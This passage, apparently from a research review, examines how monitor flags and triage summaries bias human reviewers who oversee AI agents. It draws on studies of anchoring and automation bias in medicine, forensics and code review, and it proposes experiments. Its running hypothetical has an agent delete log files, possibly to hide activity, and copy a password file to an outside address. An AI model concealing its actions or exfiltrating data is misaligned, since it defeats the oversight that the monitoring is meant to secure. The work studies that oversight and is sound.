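A result of 1 means that the reviewer moved as far as they should have. A higher result means they moved too far, and a lower one means they didn't move far enough. For example, a reviewer who has read the log and the disk record might put the chance of concealment at 2% without a flag. If the monitor sometimes notices things that reviewers overlook, so that its flag should still triple the odds, the reviewer should go up to about 6%. If they go up to 30% instead, their odds have risen 21-fold, and the excess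 is 21 divided by 3, or 7.

The definition measures the size of the error but not its cause. Double counting, ignoring the base rate and being drawn towards a number on the screen could each produce an excess of 7. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary what the reviewer reads and what they know about the monitor.

An experimenter can measure the excess by assigning flags to cases at random. The flag then has no connection with the truth, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and any average difference in judgment comes from the flag. A company can't measure the excess by comparing reviewers' verdicts on the sessions its monitor did and didn't flag, because the monitor flags sessions that look worse, and reviewers would judge those more harshly even without seeing the flags.

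That whole difference can be called a bias only if participants know the flags are random. Those who don't know about the coin may reasonably expect a flag to mean something, so it is sensible for them to move towards it. The experimenter has to tell or show them that the flags are random, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel of fortune, or let them learn it from feedback, as Meyer did with the useless warnings.

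An experimenter can also attach a flag to a session known to be harmless and count how often reviewers call it a real problem. Some reviewers would call it a problem even without the flag, so others need to judge the same session unflagged. Participants also need to see true flags and know what proportion of the flags are true, or they will have no sound basis for deciding how far to trust the monitor.

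Agarwal and colleagues kept the AI's real predictions and randomised whether the radiologists saw them. Some radiologists read every case both ways, with at least two weeks between readings. The researchers estimated the justified update by comparing the predictions and the unaided readings with a diagnosis from five specialists. This method requires a trustworthy answer for every case. An experimenter who stages the deletion of the log files knows why they disappeared, but a company that uses its own past cases usually has only the verdicts of reviewers who had already seen the flag.

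## How a flag pulls the first judgment

Psychologists have tested how machine-generated flags affect people's judgments by attaching random or deliberately wrong scores and labels to faces, fingerprints and medical scans. People's judgments usually shift toward the score or label, but the experiments conflict on whether their final decisions do too.

### Measuring an anchor's pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) turned results like that of the wheel of fortune in *Judgment under Uncertainty* into a standard measure, the anchoring index:

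anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, where anchors of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose their anchors by first having a calibration group answer the same questions without anchors. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, so both anchors were numbers that some people would have reached on their own.

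The index compares groups, so unlike the weight of advice, it doesn't require anyone to give an estimate before seeing the anchor. An experimenter could use it with reviewers who see a case and its flag together. One group might judge the deleted log files with a monitor's score of 20%, another with a score of 80%, and a calibration group with no score. But unless the reviewers knew that the scores were random, the index would include any movement that the scores justified. It also doesn't work for flags without a number, such as "possible attempt to hide activity", so experimenters compare ratings or verdicts for those.

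Psychologists disagree about why anchors work. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. A reviewer who sees a score of 80% might look for reasons to go lower and settle on the first figure that seems plausible. Other psychologists later proposed that asking whether the anchor could be right brings to mind evidence that fits it. The reviewer would then remember that the agent told nobody about the deletion and forget to consider the disk. The reviewer may also trust the monitor and assume it has detected something. Trust can't explain the effect of the wheel, since nobody would treat a spin as evidence about the United Nations, but it could explain much of the response to a machine's score.

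These accounts suggest different remedies. More time might help a reviewer who stops adjusting too soon, and a prompt to look for contrary evidence might help one with selective recall. If trust is the cause, accurate information about the monitor's error rate should help. Few experiments on machine advice separate the three, and more than one may be at work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed the BI-RADS grade, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, that they trusted it more than themselves, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the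 main reason was trust. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but the first answer suggests that reviewers sometimes move toward a machine's judgment because they have learned something from it.

### Random scores and criminal records

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 American adults play the part of a police examiner. The participants were recruited online and were not professionals. Each saw a surveillance image of an armed robber beside three men whom facial recognition software had supposedly picked out as possible matches. All three were presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned one face a "biometric confidence score" of 98, another 90 and the third 84.

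Participants rated how much each man resembled the robber on a scale from 1 to 7. Whichever face had the score of 98 received an average rating of 4.21, against 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. The random scores therefore moved the ratings by about one point, which is a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions (a partial η² of 0.10). Participants were asked how alike the faces looked, which the scores could not change, though some of the shift may have been reasonable because they did not know the scores were random.

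The participants then said which of the men, if any, was the robber. The scores made no detectable difference to their choices. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the man with a score of 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84. With so few choices, the true share for the top score could be from about 26% to 43%, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. All three scores were also high, which gave participants little reason to accuse one man over another.

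In another task, the same participants saw a different robber and three more lookalikes, each with a randomly assigned biographical note instead of a score. One man had past convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The notes barely affected the ratings, which averaged 3.53, 3.22 and 3.14. Yet of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, and 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison and could not have done it. In their abstract, Stewart and Kukucka claim an effect on misidentifications for the biographical notes but not for the scores.

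One explanation they offer is that a story sways people more than a number does. If so, a triage summary could affect a reviewer's verdict more than a bare score of 0.87. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. The men in the score task were White and those in the biography task were Black, while most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to match, and harder judgments are easier to bias. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. When asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of 149 made fewer than two errors.

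### Judgments that move without decisions, and the reverse

*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar split between judging and deciding. Irrelevant numbers had large effects on judgments of risk but did not change treatment choices. Holding the doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce the bias.

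*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found the opposite pattern. In this trial, radiology residents assessed simulated breast-imaging cases, some with a wrong risk estimate from a language model. The wrong estimates caused a small, statistically insignificant drop in the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS grades, but made their management decisions significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

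Dror and Wertheim (2011) offer an explanation for the first pattern in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, a report to the US Department of Justice. They note that bias can shift the weight a person gives to the evidence without shifting it enough to change the decision. A reviewer whose estimate rises from 5% to 15% on the deleted log files would still close the case. The second pattern may arise because a decision also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A resident may doubt the model's estimate and still not want to be the person who ignored it.

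More trials of this kind are needed on language-model advice, because language models usually write triage summaries. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the possibility that fluent, confident text makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

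Dror and Wertheim tested 23 qualified fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing normal casework, whereas Stewart and Kukucka's participants were amateurs who knew they were in an experiment. In this casework, an automated system compares a crime-scene mark with the prints on file and returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them match. The researchers altered these lists, leaving the true match out of about half and placing it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or last in the rest. Each examiner compared 160 marks with 10 or 20 candidates each, for 55,200 comparisons in all.

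The examiners spent longer on a true match when it was at the top of the list, but its rank had no overall effect on whether they missed it. They missed 26.2% of the matches at the top and 26.3% of those at the bottom, with slightly higher rates in between. Rank made a difference only when Dror and Wertheim took time into account. Examiners who compared prints quickly were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. The abstract of the journal article on the experiment, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), says that position affected missed matches, which is a broader claim than the full results support.

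False matches are closer to a reviewer wrongly accepting a flag. The examiners made 49 of them, mostly on prints ranked first or second. In 37 of these, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, which suggests a misclick. The other 12 were still concentrated near the top. However, a wrong print ranks high because the software scores it as similar to the mark, so its appearance might have misled the examiners even without the ranking.

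Dror and Wertheim's next experiment partly addressed this problem by reordering some lists at random. The false matches again clustered at the top, although there were only 31 and the analysis combined reordered lists with ordinary ones. The researchers also stretched the range of scores on some lists, which had no overall effect on how many matches the examiners missed. This agrees with Stewart and Kukucka's finding on identifications and suggests a place at the top of a queue might influence an expert more than a high score does.

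### Labels on pairs of faces

A flag is often a plain label, like those used in face-matching experiments. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Some volunteers also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Each label was right half the time. The analysis covered 343 members of the public.

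Volunteers wrongly accepted two different people as a match 25% of the time when the pair was labeled "same person", 17% when it was labeled "different people", and 19% when it had no label. The average answers under the two labels differed by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale of certainty. The shift was a full step only around the middle of the scale, although Howard and colleagues' abstract describes it as "a full step along the response scale".

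The labels seem to have changed the volunteers' decision criterion, so that they needed less resemblance to answer "same" after a "same" label. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones about as well as without labels. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 with none, and the margins of error overlapped. In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, students apparently followed wrong instructions because they never looked at their gauges. Howard's volunteers had the faces and the label on the same page, so showing reviewers the log entry beside the flag may not be enough to remove the flag's influence.

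The volunteers also followed labels from humans and computers equally, although 18% distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and only 8% distrusted a computer's. This is only weak evidence against trust as the main explanation, because almost the same share of volunteers said they trusted each source.

Half of these labels were wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system's. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which members of the British public, recruited online, used a simulated system based on a real one. In the first, 53 people matched faces alone and then with a system that they knew was right on 97.6% of pairs. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group of 46 stayed at 75%. To score so far below the system, the people using it must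 have overruled it many times when it was right.

Those people also accepted some of the system's errors. When it wrongly labeled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the control group. This figure is rough because it comes from only two pairs. Still, it shows that people can rely on a machine too little on average and be misled by it in particular cases. A monitor's false flags could likewise mislead reviewers who dismiss too many of its true ones.

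### Radiologists with wrong advice

The largest effects come from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right.

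| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the left-hand column includes any help they got from correct advice, and neither column can be compared with unaided readings. The researchers chose the 30% error rate among the later cases. But the direction of the errors matters for suspicion flags. When the AI suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than either of the other groups.

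*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a false flag. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI product and once without. The product put at least one false mark on half of the scans.

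Without the AI's marks, the three least experienced radiologists rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 readings of places the AI had falsely marked. With the marks, they gave that rating in only 7. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9, so the flags changed their decisions as well as their ratings. The three most experienced radiologists gave the "certainly not present" rating 19 times both with and without the marks. Like Skitka's aided students, the least experienced radiologists also benefited, finding every real aneurysm with the AI's help, up from 69% without it.

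Two of the nine said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding, even if they doubted it. A reviewer of AI agents could be in the same position, since there would be a record that the monitor raised a flag and the reviewer dismissed it.

### What makes the pull stronger

A machine's label seems to influence people most when the evidence is ambiguous. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people's judgments moved further toward an algorithm's label when the faces wore masks. Correct labels helped Carragher and Hancock's participants most on the pairs they found hardest, although those pairs also left the most room to improve. The deleted log files are also ambiguous, because the same command fits several explanations. A flag on that case is likely to sway an overseer more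 than a flag on an agent that had copied a password file to an outside address.

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects reviewers from wrong advice. Kim's most experienced readers showed no effect from false marks, while Dratsch's lost much of their accuracy when the advice was wrong. Kim had only three readers at each level, so chance could explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, since an aneurysm mark points to a place that an expert can check, while a BI-RADS suggestion grades a whole examination. A flag that reads "Possible attempt to hide activity" is more like the grade, because no single line in a log can confirm or refute an intention. Experience may also help less if reviewers seldom learn whether their past verdicts were right.

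The effect of the machine's stated confidence is also unclear. In Stewart and Kukucka's study, random scores changed how alike faces looked to people, but Carragher and Hancock found no difference in performance when their system added a similarity score to its "same" or "different" verdict. Telling participants exactly how accurate the system was made no difference either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a trial with phishing emails, by contrast, verdicts of "malicious" had no detectable effect.

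Carragher and Hancock also tried a system that was right on only 55% of pairs. It left people's accuracy unchanged, even when they had not been told how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock suggest that participants could partly sense its quality. The labels may also have pulled answers strongly in both directions, since the system labelled 46 of the 84 pairs correctly and 38 wrongly. If every label had moved people's answers 10 percentage points towards it, overall accuracy would have risen by only about one point. To measure the pull, an experimenter has to analyse the correctly and wrongly labelled pairs separately.

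Time pressure makes people rely on the machine more often. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the American public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered alone, then saw the answer of a system they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after 10 seconds. Much of this switching was sensible, because hurried first answers were worse and the system was usually right.

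Hua and colleagues did not find that hurried participants accepted significantly more of the system's errors, but there were only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out a difference. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second look at the faces and by 31% after 10 seconds. Confidence made a clearer difference. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. They could not look at the faces again before deciding whether to switch, whereas a reviewer can reopen the log if the queue leaves enough time.

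## How a flag narrows the explanations and places a reviewer considers

Even when a reviewer has time to reopen the log, a flag can narrow where they look in it or what they look for. Suppose an agent deleted log files and copied a password file an hour later, and the flag pointed to the deletion. With more reading time, a reviewer might find the copied password file, but the extra time would do little to help a reviewer who can think of no explanation for the deletion except concealment.

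### How explanations come to mind

Reviewers draw most of the explanations they consider from memory, because they don't work through a list of every possible cause. *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) proposes a model of this process called HyGene. In the model, the details of a case bring similar past cases to mind. The explanations of those past cases enter working memory, which can hold only a few at once. People then judge how likely an explanation is by comparing it with the others they have thought of, and look for evidence that bears on those few explanations.

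Leaving out explanations can therefore distort a verdict even if the reviewer reads all the evidence correctly. Suppose exactly one of the five explanations for the missing logs is true, and the evidence supports these probabilities: concealment 10%, a requested cleanup 30%, an automatic purge 30%, a planned test 15% and a misreading by the monitor 15%. A reviewer who thinks only of concealment and a requested cleanup will correctly judge concealment a third as likely as the cleanup, but will put its probability at 25% instead of 10%. A reviewer who thinks only of concealment and a planned test will put it at 40%.

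Experts can often rely on memory to suggest plausible explanations. *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* describes an experiment in which physicians read case histories that fitted two types of diagnosis. The order and frequency of their suggestions reflected the clinical signs and how common the diseases were, with little evidence that they neglected base rates. Reviewers of AI agents may have fewer useful memories, especially if a filter has removed most accidental deletions from their queue.

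A flag also adds its own cue. Reviewers who read "possible attempt to hide activity" before opening the log are likely to remember cases of hiding, which take up some of their limited working memory. *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* (Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio, 2014) points out that intelligence analysts, auditors and people who trace faults in nuclear power plants depend on the same process.

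The wording may also matter because it can change the direction in which a reviewer reasons. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that people overlooked other causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. This held for medical professionals thinking about mental illness and for undergraduates thinking about goals and actions. A reviewer who starts with a missing directory and asks what could have removed it is reasoning from effect to cause. The accusing summary makes it easier to reason from cause to effect, by asking whether an agent with something to hide would delete its logs. The answer is probably yes, but it leaves out other possible causes, such as the full disk. The experiments did not involve flags, so applying their results to reviewers is an inference.

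People also tend to stop searching once they have a good answer. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for missing a second abnormality after finding the first. Physicians use "premature closure" for accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a medical review, cites research that ranks premature closure among the most common failures in emergency diagnosis, often under time pressure or fatigue. It also cites an observation that diagnostic labels tend to persist when one clinician hands a patient over to the next. Detectives can develop a similar tunnel vision once they have a suspect.

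Reviewers with hundreds of other cases to read often have good reason to stop early, but a flag gives them a plausible answer before they have begun to search. A reviewer who confirms that the agent deleted the logs may close the ticket without finding the copied password file, an error called satisfaction of search. A reviewer who records "concealment" without opening the disk record would be making a different error, premature closure, and an engineer who later picks up the ticket might not question that explanation.

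### Where reviewers look

Software companies have long had developers check one another's code for faults, and many now give these reviewers a machine's comments as a starting point. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the human review. Their 29 participants were developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers prepared six small programs, each in Java and Python, and planted 48 faults across the 12 versions, ranging from misleading documentation to logic errors.

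The developers worked under three conditions. In one, they had no machine help. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this review and had GPT-4 reword it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. The analysis covered 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

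On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 identified. Their final reviews listed 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in the unaided reviews, but the median share of planted faults found was 50% in both conditions. GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of those faults on average, so the developers added few more planted faults. Most of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for other issues that unaided reviewers found and 1.6 for other issues from GPT-4. In one of the serious faults that GPT-4 missed, a program used base 8 instead of base 16 to produce hexadecimal numbers.

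GPT-4's review may have affected how well developers found the planted faults, even though the medians match. The best estimate is almost exactly no effect, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a given fault. Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small and call for replications.

The developers' comments also clustered in the places that the machine had pointed to. Together, unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review and 407 for those who started from the complete review. Individual reviewers with machine help didn't comment on significantly fewer lines, but they mostly commented on the same lines as each other. A company that assigns one reviewer to each flag might therefore notice no change in how much that person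 covers. The drawback would appear when it asked for a second opinion, because the second reviewer would tend to go to the same places. These figures count only lines that drew comments, so the developers may have read other lines and found nothing to report.

Starting from GPT-4's review didn't save time. Those reviews took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 for unaided ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Developers were about equally confident in both cases, at 3.7 and 3.5 on a five-point scale, so their confidence would not have revealed what they had missed.

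GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of the faults. Developers who had the complete review usually reported every planted fault, because they kept the comments that named them. But as a group they still covered fewer different lines than the unaided developers did. This suggests that a better tool would leave fewer faults to miss, but reviewers might be no better at finding those that remain.

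Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2024 experiment with a newer model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark of automated code reviewers, still relied on that experiment for the claim that machine reviews redirect people's attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written code submissions, lists automation bias and fatigue in reviewers as questions for future controlled studies.

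Pointing reviewers to something can also help them. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing comments from other reviewers helped 85 participants find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In another, by Fregnan and colleagues, 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. A monitor that sends a reviewer straight to the copied password file would be useful, because the reviewer might well have missed the file without the flag.

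Even a neutral label can change how people read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code except the faults the researchers inserted, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. They rotated the labels so that the same passage had one for some participants but not for others.

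Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. For one 25-line passage, the increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%. The researchers measured how closely people were reading by the length of their eye movements between fixations, and the labels made no difference to this. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they had spent more time on it.

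The label also changed what 12 of the 32 reviewers looked for. Those with more trust in AI expected clumsy code and checked its style and readability, while those with less trust expected errors of logic. Khojah and colleagues did not score which faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra attention helped. Another experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), found that the author's job title biased ratings of the code, but a note that the author had used AI did not. A label may therefore affect what reviewers look for without changing their verdict.

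### A triage note in the emergency department

Some of the most informative evidence on how a flag narrows explanations comes from hospitals. When a patient with heart failure arrives short of breath, the heart is the obvious cause, but a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, is also possible. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit. The note may say only "shortness of breath", or it may also mention heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF".

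*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) compared 108,019 such visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All patients had a diagnosis of heart failure, but the triage note mentioned it in only 4.1% of visits. The results below adjust for differences between patients, such as age and the severity of their heart failure.

| Outcome | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not mention it |
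|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot, and when they did test, they did so 15.5 minutes later. They also ordered more tests for heart failure.

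This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers expose people to different conditions. The doctors were treating real patients and had no reason to act differently for a study. The analysis also compared visits to the same doctor, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between cautious and careless doctors.

Within 30 days, clots had turned up about equally often in both groups, so the nurses' mention of heart failure seems to have contained no information about the risk of a clot (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). A careful doctor should have been as ready to test after reading it as before. Doctors would have been right to test those patients less if nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly for patients who were unlikely to have a clot.

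Nurses did not assign the notes at random, however. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had usually had it longer and spent more time in hospital with it, and they were less likely to have had cancer or an earlier clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results from a smaller sample of closely matched visits. They could not adjust for signs missing from the records, such as swollen legs or coughing up blood. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble was back, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the note.

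The margin of error in the 30-day comparison also leaves room for a real difference, allowing for a clot rate about 0.2 percentage points lower, or a fifth of the total, among patients whose note mentioned heart failure. The gap in emergency diagnoses depends on very few people. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed clots in 0.05% of the roughly 4,400 visits with such a note, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, there would have been about eleven. The gap in testing is much more secure because it is based on hundreds of patients.

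Researchers disagree about whether to call this anchoring. Ly and Song (2023), two of the original researchers, agree in their reply to critics, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, that earlier studies of anchoring had used numbers and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that an anchor mainly affects how people weigh later information and doesn't fundamentally alter their search for it. By that definition, hypothesis narrowing is a better name for what happened in the emergency departments, since the doctors ordered different tests. But test orders are only indirect evidence of what a doctor considered. Some doctors may have thought of a clot at once and decided it was too unlikely to test for.

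The longer triage note added a cause to a symptom, much as "possible attempt to hide activity" adds a motive to a deletion. If reviewers respond as the doctors did, they will open the disk record less often, or later, and spend more time on the agent's other suspicious actions. The triage note gave the familiar explanation, so the danger was that doctors would overlook a deadlier one. Because a suspicion flag gives the more serious explanation, reviewers may instead overlook harmless ones. A summary that reads "routine cleanup after repair" when the agent was hiding something would be a closer match to the triage note.

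### When a list of suggestions widens the search

Machine suggestions can also bring more explanations to mind. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, note that doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, which affect the questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. By the time doctors consult a computer, they may have formed a "cognitive set" that makes new ideas harder to accept.

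In one experiment, 297 British general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group had no help. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and a third gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of other diagnoses they had not yet ruled out. The early list had 17 entries on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. In every case, the correct diagnosis was less common than the main alternative.

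The unaided doctors were right 63% of the time, those with the early list 69%, and those with the late list 65%. The late-list result was not reliably different from having no help. The early list did not detectably change how much information the doctors gathered, so it may have worked by helping them interpret the same answers differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), a later test with actors as patients, also found that early suggestions improved accuracy.

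Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, had 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians work through 16 written cases with Isabel, a program that turns a patient's symptoms into a list of possible diagnoses. Participants listed every diagnosis they thought relevant before and after using it. Those who used Isabel early, when they knew only the patient's basic details and main complaint, went from an average of 5.64 diagnoses to 7.96. Those who used it after reading the whole case went from 5.30 to 6.19.

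By the end, the early group's lists were longer, averaging 7.06 diagnoses against the late group's 6.19, but 25% of them included the correct diagnosis, compared with 30% of the late group's. Studies of narrowing should therefore record whether a list includes the true explanation as well as how long it is.

The two experiments scored different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about late suggestions. Sibbald and colleagues gave credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list, so a late suggestion could improve the score just by being added. In the experiment with general practitioners, it had to replace a diagnosis that the doctor had already chosen.

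Language models can also widen the list of explanations a reviewer considers. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), a Google study, 20 clinicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, first alone and then with either the usual search tools or those tools plus a language model. The lists made with a language model were more comprehensive and more often included the correct diagnosis in the top ten (51.7%, against 44.4% with search tools only).

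A longer list of explanations may still affect what people check. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* reports that users of Isabel added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes and never deleted one. But in 44 episodes, they dropped an important test they had planned before using the program. Similarly, a reviewer would gain little from adding "automatic purge" to the list if they then decided not to open the disk record.

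All these programs offered several diagnoses, whereas a typical flag suggests one. The experiments show that machine advice doesn't always narrow the search, but none included a group that saw a single suggestion, so they don't prove that a single suggestion narrows it. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure from intelligence work, also starts from a list of rival explanations, but the analyst has to write the list.

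### Counting what reviewers consider

No published study appears to have counted the explanations that reviewers of AI activity consider. The log-file case would suit such an experiment because each explanation could be checked against a different record: the user's prompt for a cleanup request, the disk record for a purge, the test schedule for a planned exercise, and the directory listing to see whether the files were really logs. An experimenter could stage the deletion with a known cause and give every reviewer the same records.

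The experimenter would then assign reviewers to groups at random. One group might read the summary "possible attempt to hide activity", another "log directory deleted" and a third "routine cleanup after repair", while a control group would see only the records. Comparing the first group with the second would separate the effect of suggesting a motive from the effect of pointing out the deletion. The experimenter should also vary the true cause, so that the first group's summary is sometimes right.

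The simplest measure is to ask reviewers to list every explanation they considered. Two people who don't know which summary each reviewer saw could then sort the answers into categories, so that "disk cleanup" and "automatic purge" count as one explanation. But asking for the list before the verdict may make reviewers think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, and asking afterwards lets them invent alternatives to look thorough. The experimenter could ask half of each group before the verdict and half after it, and check whether the answers differ.

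Software can record which files reviewers open, in what order and for how long, without asking them anything. These records would show delays like the 15.5 minutes in the emergency departments, but not what a reviewer was thinking, since someone might open the disk record out of habit, or think of a purge and not check for one.

For places, the experimenter should compare reviewers with each other as well as count what each one opens. A useful measure is

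overlap = records that both reviewers opened / records that at least one of them opened

Suppose two reviewers each open 10 of a case's 40 records. If 2 of those records are the same, the reviewers have seen 18 different records between them, and their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. If 8 are the same, they have seen only 12, and their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Each reviewer opens 10 records either way, so a count of records per person would not show the difference, much as the number of lines per review did not in the experiment with GPT-4.

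Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Among the physicians and students who used Isabel early, the average number of initial hypotheses per person had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If reviewers varied as much and each judged a similar number of cases, about 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a summary that led them to consider one fewer explanation per case. Reviewers who usually think of only two or three explanations would probably vary less, so fewer people might be enough, but losing one explanation would also matter more to them.

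## How suspicion colours the evidence that comes later

A reviewer who suspects an agent will often open more records before deciding, and those records should correct a mistaken suspicion if the reviewer chooses the relevant ones and reads them fairly. In the case of the deleted log files, a reviewer who suspects concealment might search for other deletions and never look at the disk record. They might treat the agent's remark that nobody needed the old files as a cover story. If a colleague then sent them the disk record, they might doubt its clock, although they would have trusted the same clock if it had placed the deletion just after a suspicious command.

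Psychologists have studied these errors mostly in criminal investigations, where lawyers call the combination tunnel vision. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) describes a notorious Dutch example. After an attack on two children in a Schiedam park in 2000, police soon focused on Kees B, a man who had earlier propositioned a boy there. The surviving child's description did not fit him, and data from a tachograph, which records a vehicle's movements, showed that he could not have arrived in time. A court still convicted him, and he spent years in prison before the real killer confessed and DNA confirmed the confession.

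### Choosing what to look for

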